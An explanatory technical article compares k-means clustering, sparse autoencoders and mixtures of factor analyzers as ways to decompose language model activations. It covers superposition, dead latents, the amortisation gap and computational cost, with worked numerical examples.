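# Dictionary learning and clustering as ways to decompose neural network activations

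## What it means to decompose an activation

Dictionary learning and clustering are two families of methods for summarising a neural network's internal activity. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each input position. An activation contains 512 numbers in one much-studied small language model and several thousand in larger ones. A *decomposition* is a fitted model that expresses every activation from a layer in terms of a fixed set of learned parts, called *components*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, fit decompositions because nobody can reason about thousands of raw numbers at once, but a handful of recurring parts might be manageable.

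### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Every layer reads the running vectors and adds something to them. Its attention module brings in information from other positions, and its MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector is the *residual stream*. Leaving normalisation aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

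$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the token at the input, and the other terms are what each attention module and MLP has added so far. Later layers see the work of earlier ones only through this sum, which makes the residual stream an obvious thing to decompose. Researchers also decompose the numbers inside an MLP, or the output of a single module before it joins the sum.

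### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect the simplest way of reading an activation, one number at a time, to work in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out one axis over another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If a random linear map is applied to the embeddings and undone in the weights that come next, the result is an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

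Inside an MLP, the coordinates do have a special status because a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each of them separately. Researchers usually keep the word *neuron* for coordinates of this kind. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and an older image classifier has one that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron simultaneously and silence or stimulate any of them, but this access doesn't let them assign a single meaning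 to a polysemantic neuron's activity.

One explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A feature is, loosely, some property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The slight overlap between these directions causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

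Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then reconstruct the features through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored extra features at oblique angles to one another.

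For example, five features can be represented by arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature active at strength 1 then registers as about 0.31 on each neighbouring arrow (the cosine of 72 degrees) and as a negative number on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if two features two places apart are both active at strength 1, the same procedure gives zero for both and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. The scheme works only if such collisions are rare, which is why the hypothesis needs features to be sparse.

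It is still unclear whether large language models represent features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings in toy networks carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons aren't conclusive evidence, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't prove the hypothesis either.

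### One point, described two ways

Suppose each activation in a layer had only two numbers, and four of the activations were (4.2, 1.6), (3.8, 2.4) and their negatives, (−4.2, −1.6) and (−3.8, −2.4). On a plot, the first two points are close together at the upper right, and the other two are close together at the lower left.

Clustering describes a point by the group it belongs to. The upper-right group has its mean position, or *centroid*, at (4, 2), so clustering labels the point (4.2, 1.6) "upper right" and approximates it as (4, 2). This description is short, but it omits the point's offset from the centroid, (0.2, −0.4).

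Dictionary learning describes the same point as a sum of arrows called *dictionary atoms*, which are directions that many activations share. Suppose the dictionary contains the arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), along with their opposites. Then (4.2, 1.6) is exactly 3 times the first arrow plus 2 times the second, and its neighbour (3.8, 2.4) is 2 times the first plus 3 times the second. The dictionary distinguishes the two points by how much of each atom they contain, whereas the clustering gives them the same description.

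Four methods will come up repeatedly.

**K-means**, the standard clustering method, places $K$ centroids so that activations lie close to their nearest one, then represents each activation by that centroid.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and describes each activation by its coordinates along the first few. The result is also a sum of arrows, but PCA can have no more arrows than there are dimensions, and it generally uses every arrow it keeps to describe each activation. On the four points above, one principal direction, along (2, 1), gives the same reconstruction as two centroids.

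A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a network with one hidden layer that reconstructs each activation from a few atoms. It usually has more hidden units, called *latents*, than the activation has dimensions, and each latent's value is the coefficient of one atom. The SAE approximates an activation $x$ as $b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $b$ is a constant offset, the $d_i$ are the atoms, and the $f_i(x)$ are the latent values, nearly all of which are zero on any given input.

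**Local low-rank models** give each cluster a few directions of its own. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits one such model, a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), to language model activations. Each region in an MFA has a centroid and a small number of *loadings*, which are directions of variation that apply only in that region. The number of loadings is the region's *rank*. The upper-right pair needs only one loading, along (1, −2), because adding 0.2 times that loading to the centroid gives the pair exactly.

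There is some evidence for both pictures. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both, and the activations for the first two added up to roughly the activation for the third. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, and what holds for two objects may not hold for hundreds of abstract properties. For the picture based on regions, Shafran and colleagues rely on earlier measurements in which activations cluster by meaning, with only a few degrees of freedom inside each cluster. These findings are compatible with each other, and the four points fit either description.

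### Reconstructing, naming and using

People want a decomposition to do three things: reconstruct the activations with little error, produce parts that a person can name, and produce parts that the network itself uses. A method can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and much of the disagreement about these methods comes from mistaking one kind of success for another.

The usual score for reconstruction is *explained variance*: one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared deviation from the mean,

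$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt version of activation $x_j$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Some papers report the subtracted fraction instead, under the name "fraction of variance unexplained". For the four points, the mean is (0, 0) and each point's squared distance from it is 20.2, for a total of 80.8. The two centroids miss each point by a squared distance of 0.2, or 0.8 in all. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.8/80.8, about 0.99. The dictionary of four arrows scores 1.

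That comparison is unfair because the dictionary had more components and coefficients to work with. For an SAE, the number of coefficients in use is usually measured by *L0*, the number of latents active on an input, generally averaged over many inputs. In the example, L0 is 2. These numbers affect a model's *expressiveness*, the range of activation patterns it can represent with a given number of components and coefficients. Two centroids alone can represent only two points, while four arrows, two of them active at a time, can reach any point in the plane, including regions where no activation ever falls.

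Two codes can carry much the same usable information but differ greatly in how well a person can understand their parts. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compressed word vectors in two ways, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and a sparse non-negative code. The two did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans. But on a test of interpretability with human judges, precision was 46% for singular value decomposition and 92% for the sparse code.

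*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the parts correspond to what the network uses. Researchers test it by changing the parts and observing the network's behaviour. High explained variance doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The clustering explains 99% of the variance in the two-number network, but suppose the next layer uses only $x_1 - 2x_2$. This quantity is 1 for (4.2, 1.6) and −1 for (3.8, 2.4), but replacing either point with the centroid (4, 2) makes it 0, so the clustering loses all the information the next layer uses.

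Real networks show a milder version of the same gap. For *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) replaced the network's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the network became at predicting text. SAEs on the residual stream consistently worsened prediction more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same for all three. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that small errors in the residual stream matter more because all later layers depend on it. They also caution that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

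A good name also doesn't show that the network uses a part. One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, so "Arabic script" is a good name for it. But an SAE learns from activations alone, and, as they acknowledge, its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the network's computation. They therefore set this latent to zero and ran the rest of the network. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse, which is evidence that the network uses the latent, and looking at examples could not have provided that evidence.

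### A short history

The idea of sparse sums comes from neuroscience. Barlow proposed in the 1960s that brains represent the world with a few active signals at a time. In 1996, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums and found that the resulting parts resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Researchers later applied sparse coding to word vectors, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied it to the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model. SAEs followed in 2023, in independent work by Bricken and colleagues and by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (preprint 2023, published 2024). Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) took an approach closer to clustering in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuning networks to compute with a few entries from a fixed list of vectors,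 but SAEs became the default. In 2026, Shafran and colleagues returned to local models, fitting MFAs with up to 32,000 regions to two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this on a language model before, though the method dates from 1996.

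## Fitting k-means, a sparse autoencoder and a mixture of local models

All three methods start from a large sample of activations from one layer and depend on squared distances, which makes them sensitive to a few very large activations. An activation 100 times as long as the others can add 10,000 times as much squared error, so fitting that one vector may reduce the total error more than improving the fit to thousands of ordinary ones. Transformers often produce activations this large at the first token of a sequence.

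Researchers deal with the problem before fitting. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. They then multiplied all the activations from a layer by one constant so that their mean squared length was 1. This let them reuse the same training settings across layers whose raw activations differ in size by orders of magnitude, but an unusually long activation stays just as long relative to the others. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) subtracted the mean of each activation's entries, then rescaled the activation to length 1. This prevents any activation from dominating through its length, but it also removes the length from the SAE's input. That may matter little in a model such as GPT-2, which applies a similar normalisation before each attention module and MLP.

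### K-means

K-means looks for $K$ centroids $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, and an assignment $c(j)$ of each activation $x_j$ to one of them, that minimise

$$\sum_j \lVert x_j - \mu_{c(j)} \rVert^2.$$

Solving for both at once is impractical, but either is easy if the other is fixed. As Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, set out, the best centroids for given groups are the group means, and the best groups for given centroids put each activation with its nearest centroid. The standard algorithm alternates between the two:

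1. Choose $K$ starting centroids.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step can increase the total error, so the algorithm always converges, but the result can be very bad. The four points from the previous section show this. Two of them, (4.2, 1.6) and (3.8, 2.4), are at the upper right, and their negatives are at the lower left. If both starting centroids are upper-right points, each lower-left point joins whichever centroid is slightly closer, which puts (4.2, 1.6) with (−3.8, −2.4), and (3.8, 2.4) with (−4.2, −1.6). The group means are then (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). Every point is already nearest to its own group's mean, so the algorithm stops with a total squared error of 80, compared with 0.8 for the correct grouping, which separates the upper-right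 points from the lower-left ones.

*Seeding*, the choice of starting centroids, therefore matters a lot. The usual method, k-means++, picks the first centroid at random from the data and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick is (4.2, 1.6), its neighbour has about a 1 in 200 chance of being the second, compared with 1 in 3 under uniform sampling. K-means++ updates the distances for the whole dataset after every pick, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of centroids. AFK-MC² approximates the same choice by random sampling. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) uses AFK-MC² as the default seeding for very large mixture models.

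Step 2 also takes a lot of computation at this scale. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so comparing it with 32,000 centroids takes about 131 million multiplications. Running the step once on 4 million activations takes roughly $5 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications. Approximate search reduces this number by sorting the centroids into coarse groups and comparing each activation only with centroids in the closest few groups. The search will miss the nearest centroid for some activations, but the total error still can't increase as long as each activation is always compared with its current centroid.

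The clearest sign of a failed fit is an empty cluster, which occurs when a centroid isn't the nearest one to any activation and so has no mean to move to. A common remedy is to move the centroid to an activation that the current centroids approximate badly. Very small clusters can also indicate a problem with outliers, because k-means may use a centroid for just one or two enormous activations, leaving fewer centroids for the rest.

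### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE computes its latent values with an encoder and rebuilds the activation with a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary atoms, and $\sigma$ is an activation rule that sets most latents to zero. The encoder needs its own weights because atoms overlap. For example, the point (4.2, 1.6) has coefficients of 3 and 2 on the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but its dot products with them are 4.2 and 3.8 because each includes part of the other atom's contribution. Encoder rows of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give the correct values, 3 and 2.

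There are three common activation rules. The table applies each to two sets of encoder outputs.

| Rule | (5, 2, 0.4, −1) becomes | (5, 0.4, 0.3, −1) becomes | Sparsity depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (5, 2, 0.4, 0) | (5, 0.4, 0.3, 0) | The weight of an L1 penalty |
| TopK, with $k = 2$ | (5, 2, 0, 0) | (5, 0.4, 0, 0) | The choice of $k$ |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 | (5, 2, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | The weight of an L0 penalty |

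**ReLU with an L1 penalty** was the original choice. ReLU alone doesn't make the code sparse, so the loss adds the sum of the latent values to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The atoms must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the atoms longer, without making the code any sparser.

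The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times one atom of length 1. The loss for a latent value $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is smallest at 2.5, even though 3 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues tested for this *shrinkage* in trained SAEs. They kept the set of active latents for each input but recomputed the values to minimise reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs the values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller, with no average tendency to rise or fall. Recomputing the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so shrinkage isn't the only weakness of the ReLU version.

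**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the squared error, and the user chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents regardless of how many it needs. In the table's second example, TopK keeps a weak value of 0.4 only because it has to keep $k$ latents.

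**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The loss penalises this number with the term $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, which creates no pressure to shrink the latents that stay active. But the number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Lieberum and colleagues used a *straight-through estimator*, which substitutes an artificial slope within a narrow window around the threshold. Too wide a window worsens reconstruction, while too narrow a window makes the gradient estimates so noisy that the thresholds don't train and the SAE isn't sparse.

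Whatever the rule, training usually uses gradient descent on small random batches. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, and reset every atom to length 1 after each update. Budd and colleagues propose a procedure closer to k-means. They alternate between taking gradient steps on the encoder and solving exactly for the best decoder, which is an ordinary least-squares problem when the encoder is fixed. This did better than plain gradient descent when training data were scarce, both on images of handwritten digits and on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

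### Dead latents

A latent is *dead* if it no longer activates on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Dead latents are hard to revive because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change them.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of an SAE's latents died without countermeasures. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024), an SAE for GPT-2 had 16,896 latents, 71% of which were dead by the end of training. That left about 4,900 working latents, so an SAE's nominal size can greatly overstate how many components it has.

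To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its atom, so that the latent at first responds to inputs that point along its own direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains a group of dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This gives the dead latents a gradient and directs them towards parts of the data that the SAE reconstructs badly. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

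### The amortisation gap

An SAE can produce the wrong coefficients even with a good dictionary and no dead latents. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation to find the coefficients that best balance accuracy and sparsity. An SAE's encoder is trained once and then produces each code in a single pass, which *amortises* the computation over all inputs. This can leave an *amortisation gap*, the shortfall between the encoder's code and the best one available with the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

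O'Neill and Klindt proved that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU can't meet this standard if there are more features than dimensions, even when the activation contains enough information to recover the true code. Suppose there are $N$ features in a space of $M$ dimensions, with $M < N$, and any two features can occur together. The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction:

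1. When one feature occurs alone, the linear map must give that feature's latent the correct value and give every other latent zero or less.
2. When two features occur together, their outputs from the linear map add. The first feature's latent gets its correct value plus a contribution from the second feature, which step 1 limits to zero or less. For the total to be correct, that contribution must be exactly zero.
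3. The same holds for every pair, so each of the $N$ features must affect its own latent and no other. A linear map can do this only if the activation has at least $N$ dimensions, but it has only $M$.

The theorem covers cases where a better search would find the right answer but the SAE does not. The five arrows around a circle in the previous section are a harder case. Two arrows that are two places apart add up to a vector that points exactly along the arrow between them, so no encoder could distinguish that pair from a weaker activation of the middle feature.

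O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap by generating synthetic activations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, and checking how well each method's coefficients correlated with the true ones. When they supplied the correct dictionary, an encoder with an additional hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. The tests covered only SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the synthetic features occurred independently of one another, so the results may not carry over to newer SAEs or real activations.

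There is some evidence of a gap in real language models too. On GPT-2, O'Neill and Klindt found that the larger encoder left 5.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the SAE, with about 40 active latents each. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) isolates the encoder's share of the error by freezing the dictionary and replacing the encoder with *orthogonal matching pursuit*. This method picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of an activation, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats. The replacement increased the share of the language model's lost prediction quality that the reconstruction recovers, by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. Those gains were for a highly compressed dictionary whose atoms have seven non-zero entries each, and the gap was smaller for less compressed dictionaries.

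The gap affects interpretation as well as accuracy. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that an incorrect code lists the wrong features as active, no matter how good the reconstruction is. It adds, citing earlier work, that the error is largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies, as they probably do in language models.

A common objection to stronger encoders is that they might extract features the network never uses. O'Neill and Klindt reply that many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce the activations, so allowing only one linear step to read them may be too cautious. In their GPT-2 test, automated explanations were about as accurate for the larger encoder's features as for the SAE's, but this doesn't show whether the network uses those features.

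### Mixtures of factor analyzers

An MFA is a probability model, so it describes how an activation might have arisen. First, choose a region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Next, draw a short list of coordinates $z$, one per loading, from a standard normal distribution. The activation is then

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are its loadings, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that is independent in each dimension. The noise variances form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$, which all regions share. The activations from one region therefore have covariance

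$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi.$$

Each region is a cloud that stretches along a few directions and is thin in the others. Only the subspace that the loadings span is meaningful, since rotating the loadings within it leaves $C_k$ unchanged.

Shafran and colleagues fit the centroids, loadings, noise variances and region probabilities together, by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood of a batch of $B$ activations:

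$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_k, C_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$ is the normal density with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k$. Its logarithm contains two opposing terms. One is a squared distance from the centroid that gives less weight to an offset along a loading than to an equal offset in a direction where the region varies little. The other penalises regions for spreading out, which prevents them from growing to cover everything.

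The traditional way to fit an MFA is expectation-maximisation (EM). Like k-means with partial assignments, EM calculates how much each activation belongs to each region, re-estimates the regions, and repeats. In *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Gepperth (2023) argues that gradient descent on small batches avoids the difficulties EM has with very large datasets. He also shows that training only needs to invert matrices whose width is the number of loadings. With 10 loadings, these are 10 × 10, whereas the full covariance matrix for Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 × 4,096.

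Once the model is fitted, Bayes' rule gives the *responsibility* of each region for an activation, meaning the probability that the region produced it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

The position within a region is the average value of $z$ given the activation, called the *posterior mean*:

$$\hat{z}_k = \left(I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k\right)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k).$$

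The reconstruction is the sum of $\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k$ over all regions, weighted by responsibility. In the four-point example, the upper-right region has centroid (4, 2), one loading (0.2, −0.4) and a noise variance of 0.01 in each dimension. For the point (4.2, 1.6), the matrix product $W^\top \Psi^{-1} W$ equals 20, so $\hat{z} = 20/21 \approx 0.95$. The other region's responsibility is practically zero, so the reconstruction is about (4.19, 1.62). This is slightly closer to the centroid than the true point is, because the model treats part of the offset as noise. An MFA therefore shrinks its coefficients too, but by a proportion that depends on the noise, whereas an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount.

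Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on residual-stream activations, using three sizes (1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions) at two layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The layers were about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. Every region had rank 10, a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training manageable. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public text dataset, or about 3,100 activations per region at the largest size. They initialized the centroids with k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and the loadings with random numbers.

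They also compared this initialization with two simpler ones: placing centroids on randomly chosen activations, and drawing them from a normal distribution independent of the data. They stopped training when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

| Starting centroids | Steps to converge | Mean distance between final centroids (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 |
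| K-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 |

Initializing the centroids with k-means gave the best likelihood of the three methods. Starting from random activations converged slightly sooner and didn't require running k-means first, but the fit was worse. It also left the centroids farthest apart on average, so wide spacing alone doesn't indicate a good fit. Starting from random numbers took the longest to converge and often led to poor solutions. The distances between those centroids vary by only 14% of the mean. This suggests that the centroids never adapted properly to the data, because random points in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart.

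Starting positions matter so much because each activation influences a region in proportion to the region's responsibility for it. A region that starts far from all the data has almost no responsibility for any activation, so it hardly moves, much like a dead latent. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* reports that less informed seeding sometimes left regions with no data points, and their probability $\pi_k$ fell to zero. A simple test for wasted regions is to check for very small $\pi_k$.

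Outliers can distort the loadings as well as the centroids. *Robust estimation for mixtures of Gaussian factor analyzers* (2015) initialises each region from a small random sample of observations, and warns that gross outliers in the sample can greatly inflate the region's variance in some directions. In a fitted MFA, a loading that is far longer than the rest may reflect a few extreme activations.

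### Inputs far from every region

An MFA describes only the parts of activation space that its training data covered. Shafran and colleagues warn that it may assign an unfamiliar activation to the nearest region even if no region fits, and that the reconstruction error is then high. Adding regions improves coverage of the training data but doesn't guarantee a good fit for inputs unlike that data.

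The responsibilities don't reveal this problem, because they always add up to 1. In the four-point example, the point (20, 10) is far from all four points, yet the upper-right region still has a responsibility of almost exactly 1 for it. The point's offset from the centroid is perpendicular to the region's only loading, so $\hat{z}$ is zero and the reconstruction is (4, 2), with a squared error of 320. The total density $\sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$ is a better warning, because it is extremely small at (20, 10).

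K-means fails in the same way, and a large distance to the nearest centroid is the warning sign. The dictionary from the previous section reconstructs (20, 10) exactly by adding two atoms, each multiplied by 12.5. But accurate reconstruction of an unfamiliar input doesn't show that the atoms still represent what they did on the training data.

### What training and inference cost

SAEs need a lot of data. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Storing the activations for those tokens from one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. Training the Gemma Scope collection of over 2,000 SAEs used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

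Larger dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about twice as much compute to process, so the total compute roughly triples.

The MFAs used far less data, but each region takes more computation to evaluate than a latent. For every activation, the MFA computes a distance and 10 coordinates per region. With 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, compared with 131 million for k-means with the same number of centroids and 540 million for the encoder of an SAE with 131,000 latents. By this rough count, the MFA would need about 30 passes through its 100 million activations to use as much computation as running that encoder on 8 billion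 tokens.

Optimising each code separately to try to close the amortisation gap takes the most computation at inference. Each round of optimisation takes about as many operations as a full pass through the SAE, according to O'Neill and Klindt's formulas. For their GPT-2 SAE, a single pass takes about 52 million operations, so 100 rounds would take about 5.2 billion.

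## What each kind of model can and cannot express

A model's form limits what it can represent, however well it is trained. Clustering assigns each activation to one of several groups, while a dictionary represents an activation as several parts present together. Language contains both kinds of structure. The current token may be "the" or "of" but never both, whereas a passage can be in Korean, formal in tone and about contract law at once.

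### One active part or several

K-means is the special case of sparse coding in which each code has one active atom, whose coefficient is always 1. Budd and colleagues show this by writing a cluster assignment as a code, with a 1 for the assigned cluster and a 0 for every other. If the atoms are the centroids, the squared reconstruction error of this code is the k-means objective.

A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can come as close to this as one likes, provided that its atoms may have any length. Let the atom of latent $i$ be the centroid $\mu_i$, and choose the encoder weights and bias so that the latent's value before TopK is

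$$1 + \varepsilon\left(\mu_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2\right) = 1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\lVert x \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2\right).$$

The latent for the nearest centroid has the largest value, so TopK keeps it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the latent's value approaches 1 and the reconstruction approaches the centroid.

An MFA also has one active part, but that part has several coordinates. Shafran and colleagues write the reconstruction as a matrix times a code. The matrix has one column for each centroid and each loading vector, so 32,000 regions of rank 10 give 352,000 columns. When one region has all the responsibility, only its 11 entries in the code can be non-zero. These are a 1 for the centroid and 10 coordinates that can be positive or negative.

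| Model | Active on one activation | Free coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | One centroid | None |
| TopK SAE, $k = 1$ | One atom | One, usually non-negative |
| SAE in general | Several atoms, in any combination | One per active atom, usually non-negative |
| MFA of rank $R$ | One region, if responsibility is concentrated | $R$, positive or negative |

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) connects clustering and dictionary learning. Suppose every activation lies in one of $K$ subspaces, each spanned by $d$ directions. Together, these directions form a dictionary of $Kd$ atoms, and the atoms active for any one activation must all come from the same group of $d$. Replacing this restriction with the requirement that only a few atoms be active gives the ordinary sparse dictionary model.

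Each set of $k$ atoms spans a subspace, so a dictionary of $n$ atoms with $k$ active describes a union of $\binom{n}{k}$ subspaces, as *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms* (2011) sets out. Six atoms taken two at a time give 15 planes, and each atom lies in five of them. *Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (2007) suggests that one can find a sparsifying dictionary by finding a small collection of subspaces that contains the data, and vice versa.

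In this sense, a sparse dictionary is itself a mixture of a huge number of subspaces that share atoms. This sharing lets a few atoms describe many combinations, but it also means that adjusting one subspace changes others.

### Why soft responsibilities don't make a sum

An MFA's reconstruction is a weighted average of the reconstructions that all its regions would give separately. Like a dictionary, it sums contributions, but its weights are responsibilities, which total 1 and measure uncertainty about which single region the activation belongs to.

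Suppose property A puts activations near (4, 0), property B puts them near (0, 4), and an activation with both properties is at (4, 4). An MFA has one region for A and one for B, equally common, with no loadings and a noise variance of 0.25 in each dimension. The point (4, 4) is equally far from both centroids, so each region gets a responsibility of 0.5 and the reconstruction is (2, 2), with a squared error of 8. A dictionary with one atom along each axis reconstructs (4, 4) exactly.

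A small change in the activation is enough to remove this equal split. At (4.2, 3.8), region A has a responsibility of 0.998, and the reconstruction is almost exactly (4, 0), although the activation contains nearly as much of B as of A. Shafran and colleagues show a similar concentration in real models. When they plotted how an MFA builds its reconstruction piece by piece, the path had just two segments, one for a centroid and one for a local offset.

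An MFA can represent (4, 4) properly if it has a third region there, or if region A has a loading along (0, 1), which treats B as an offset from A. But that loading is separate from region B, so the model doesn't record that both stand for the same property.

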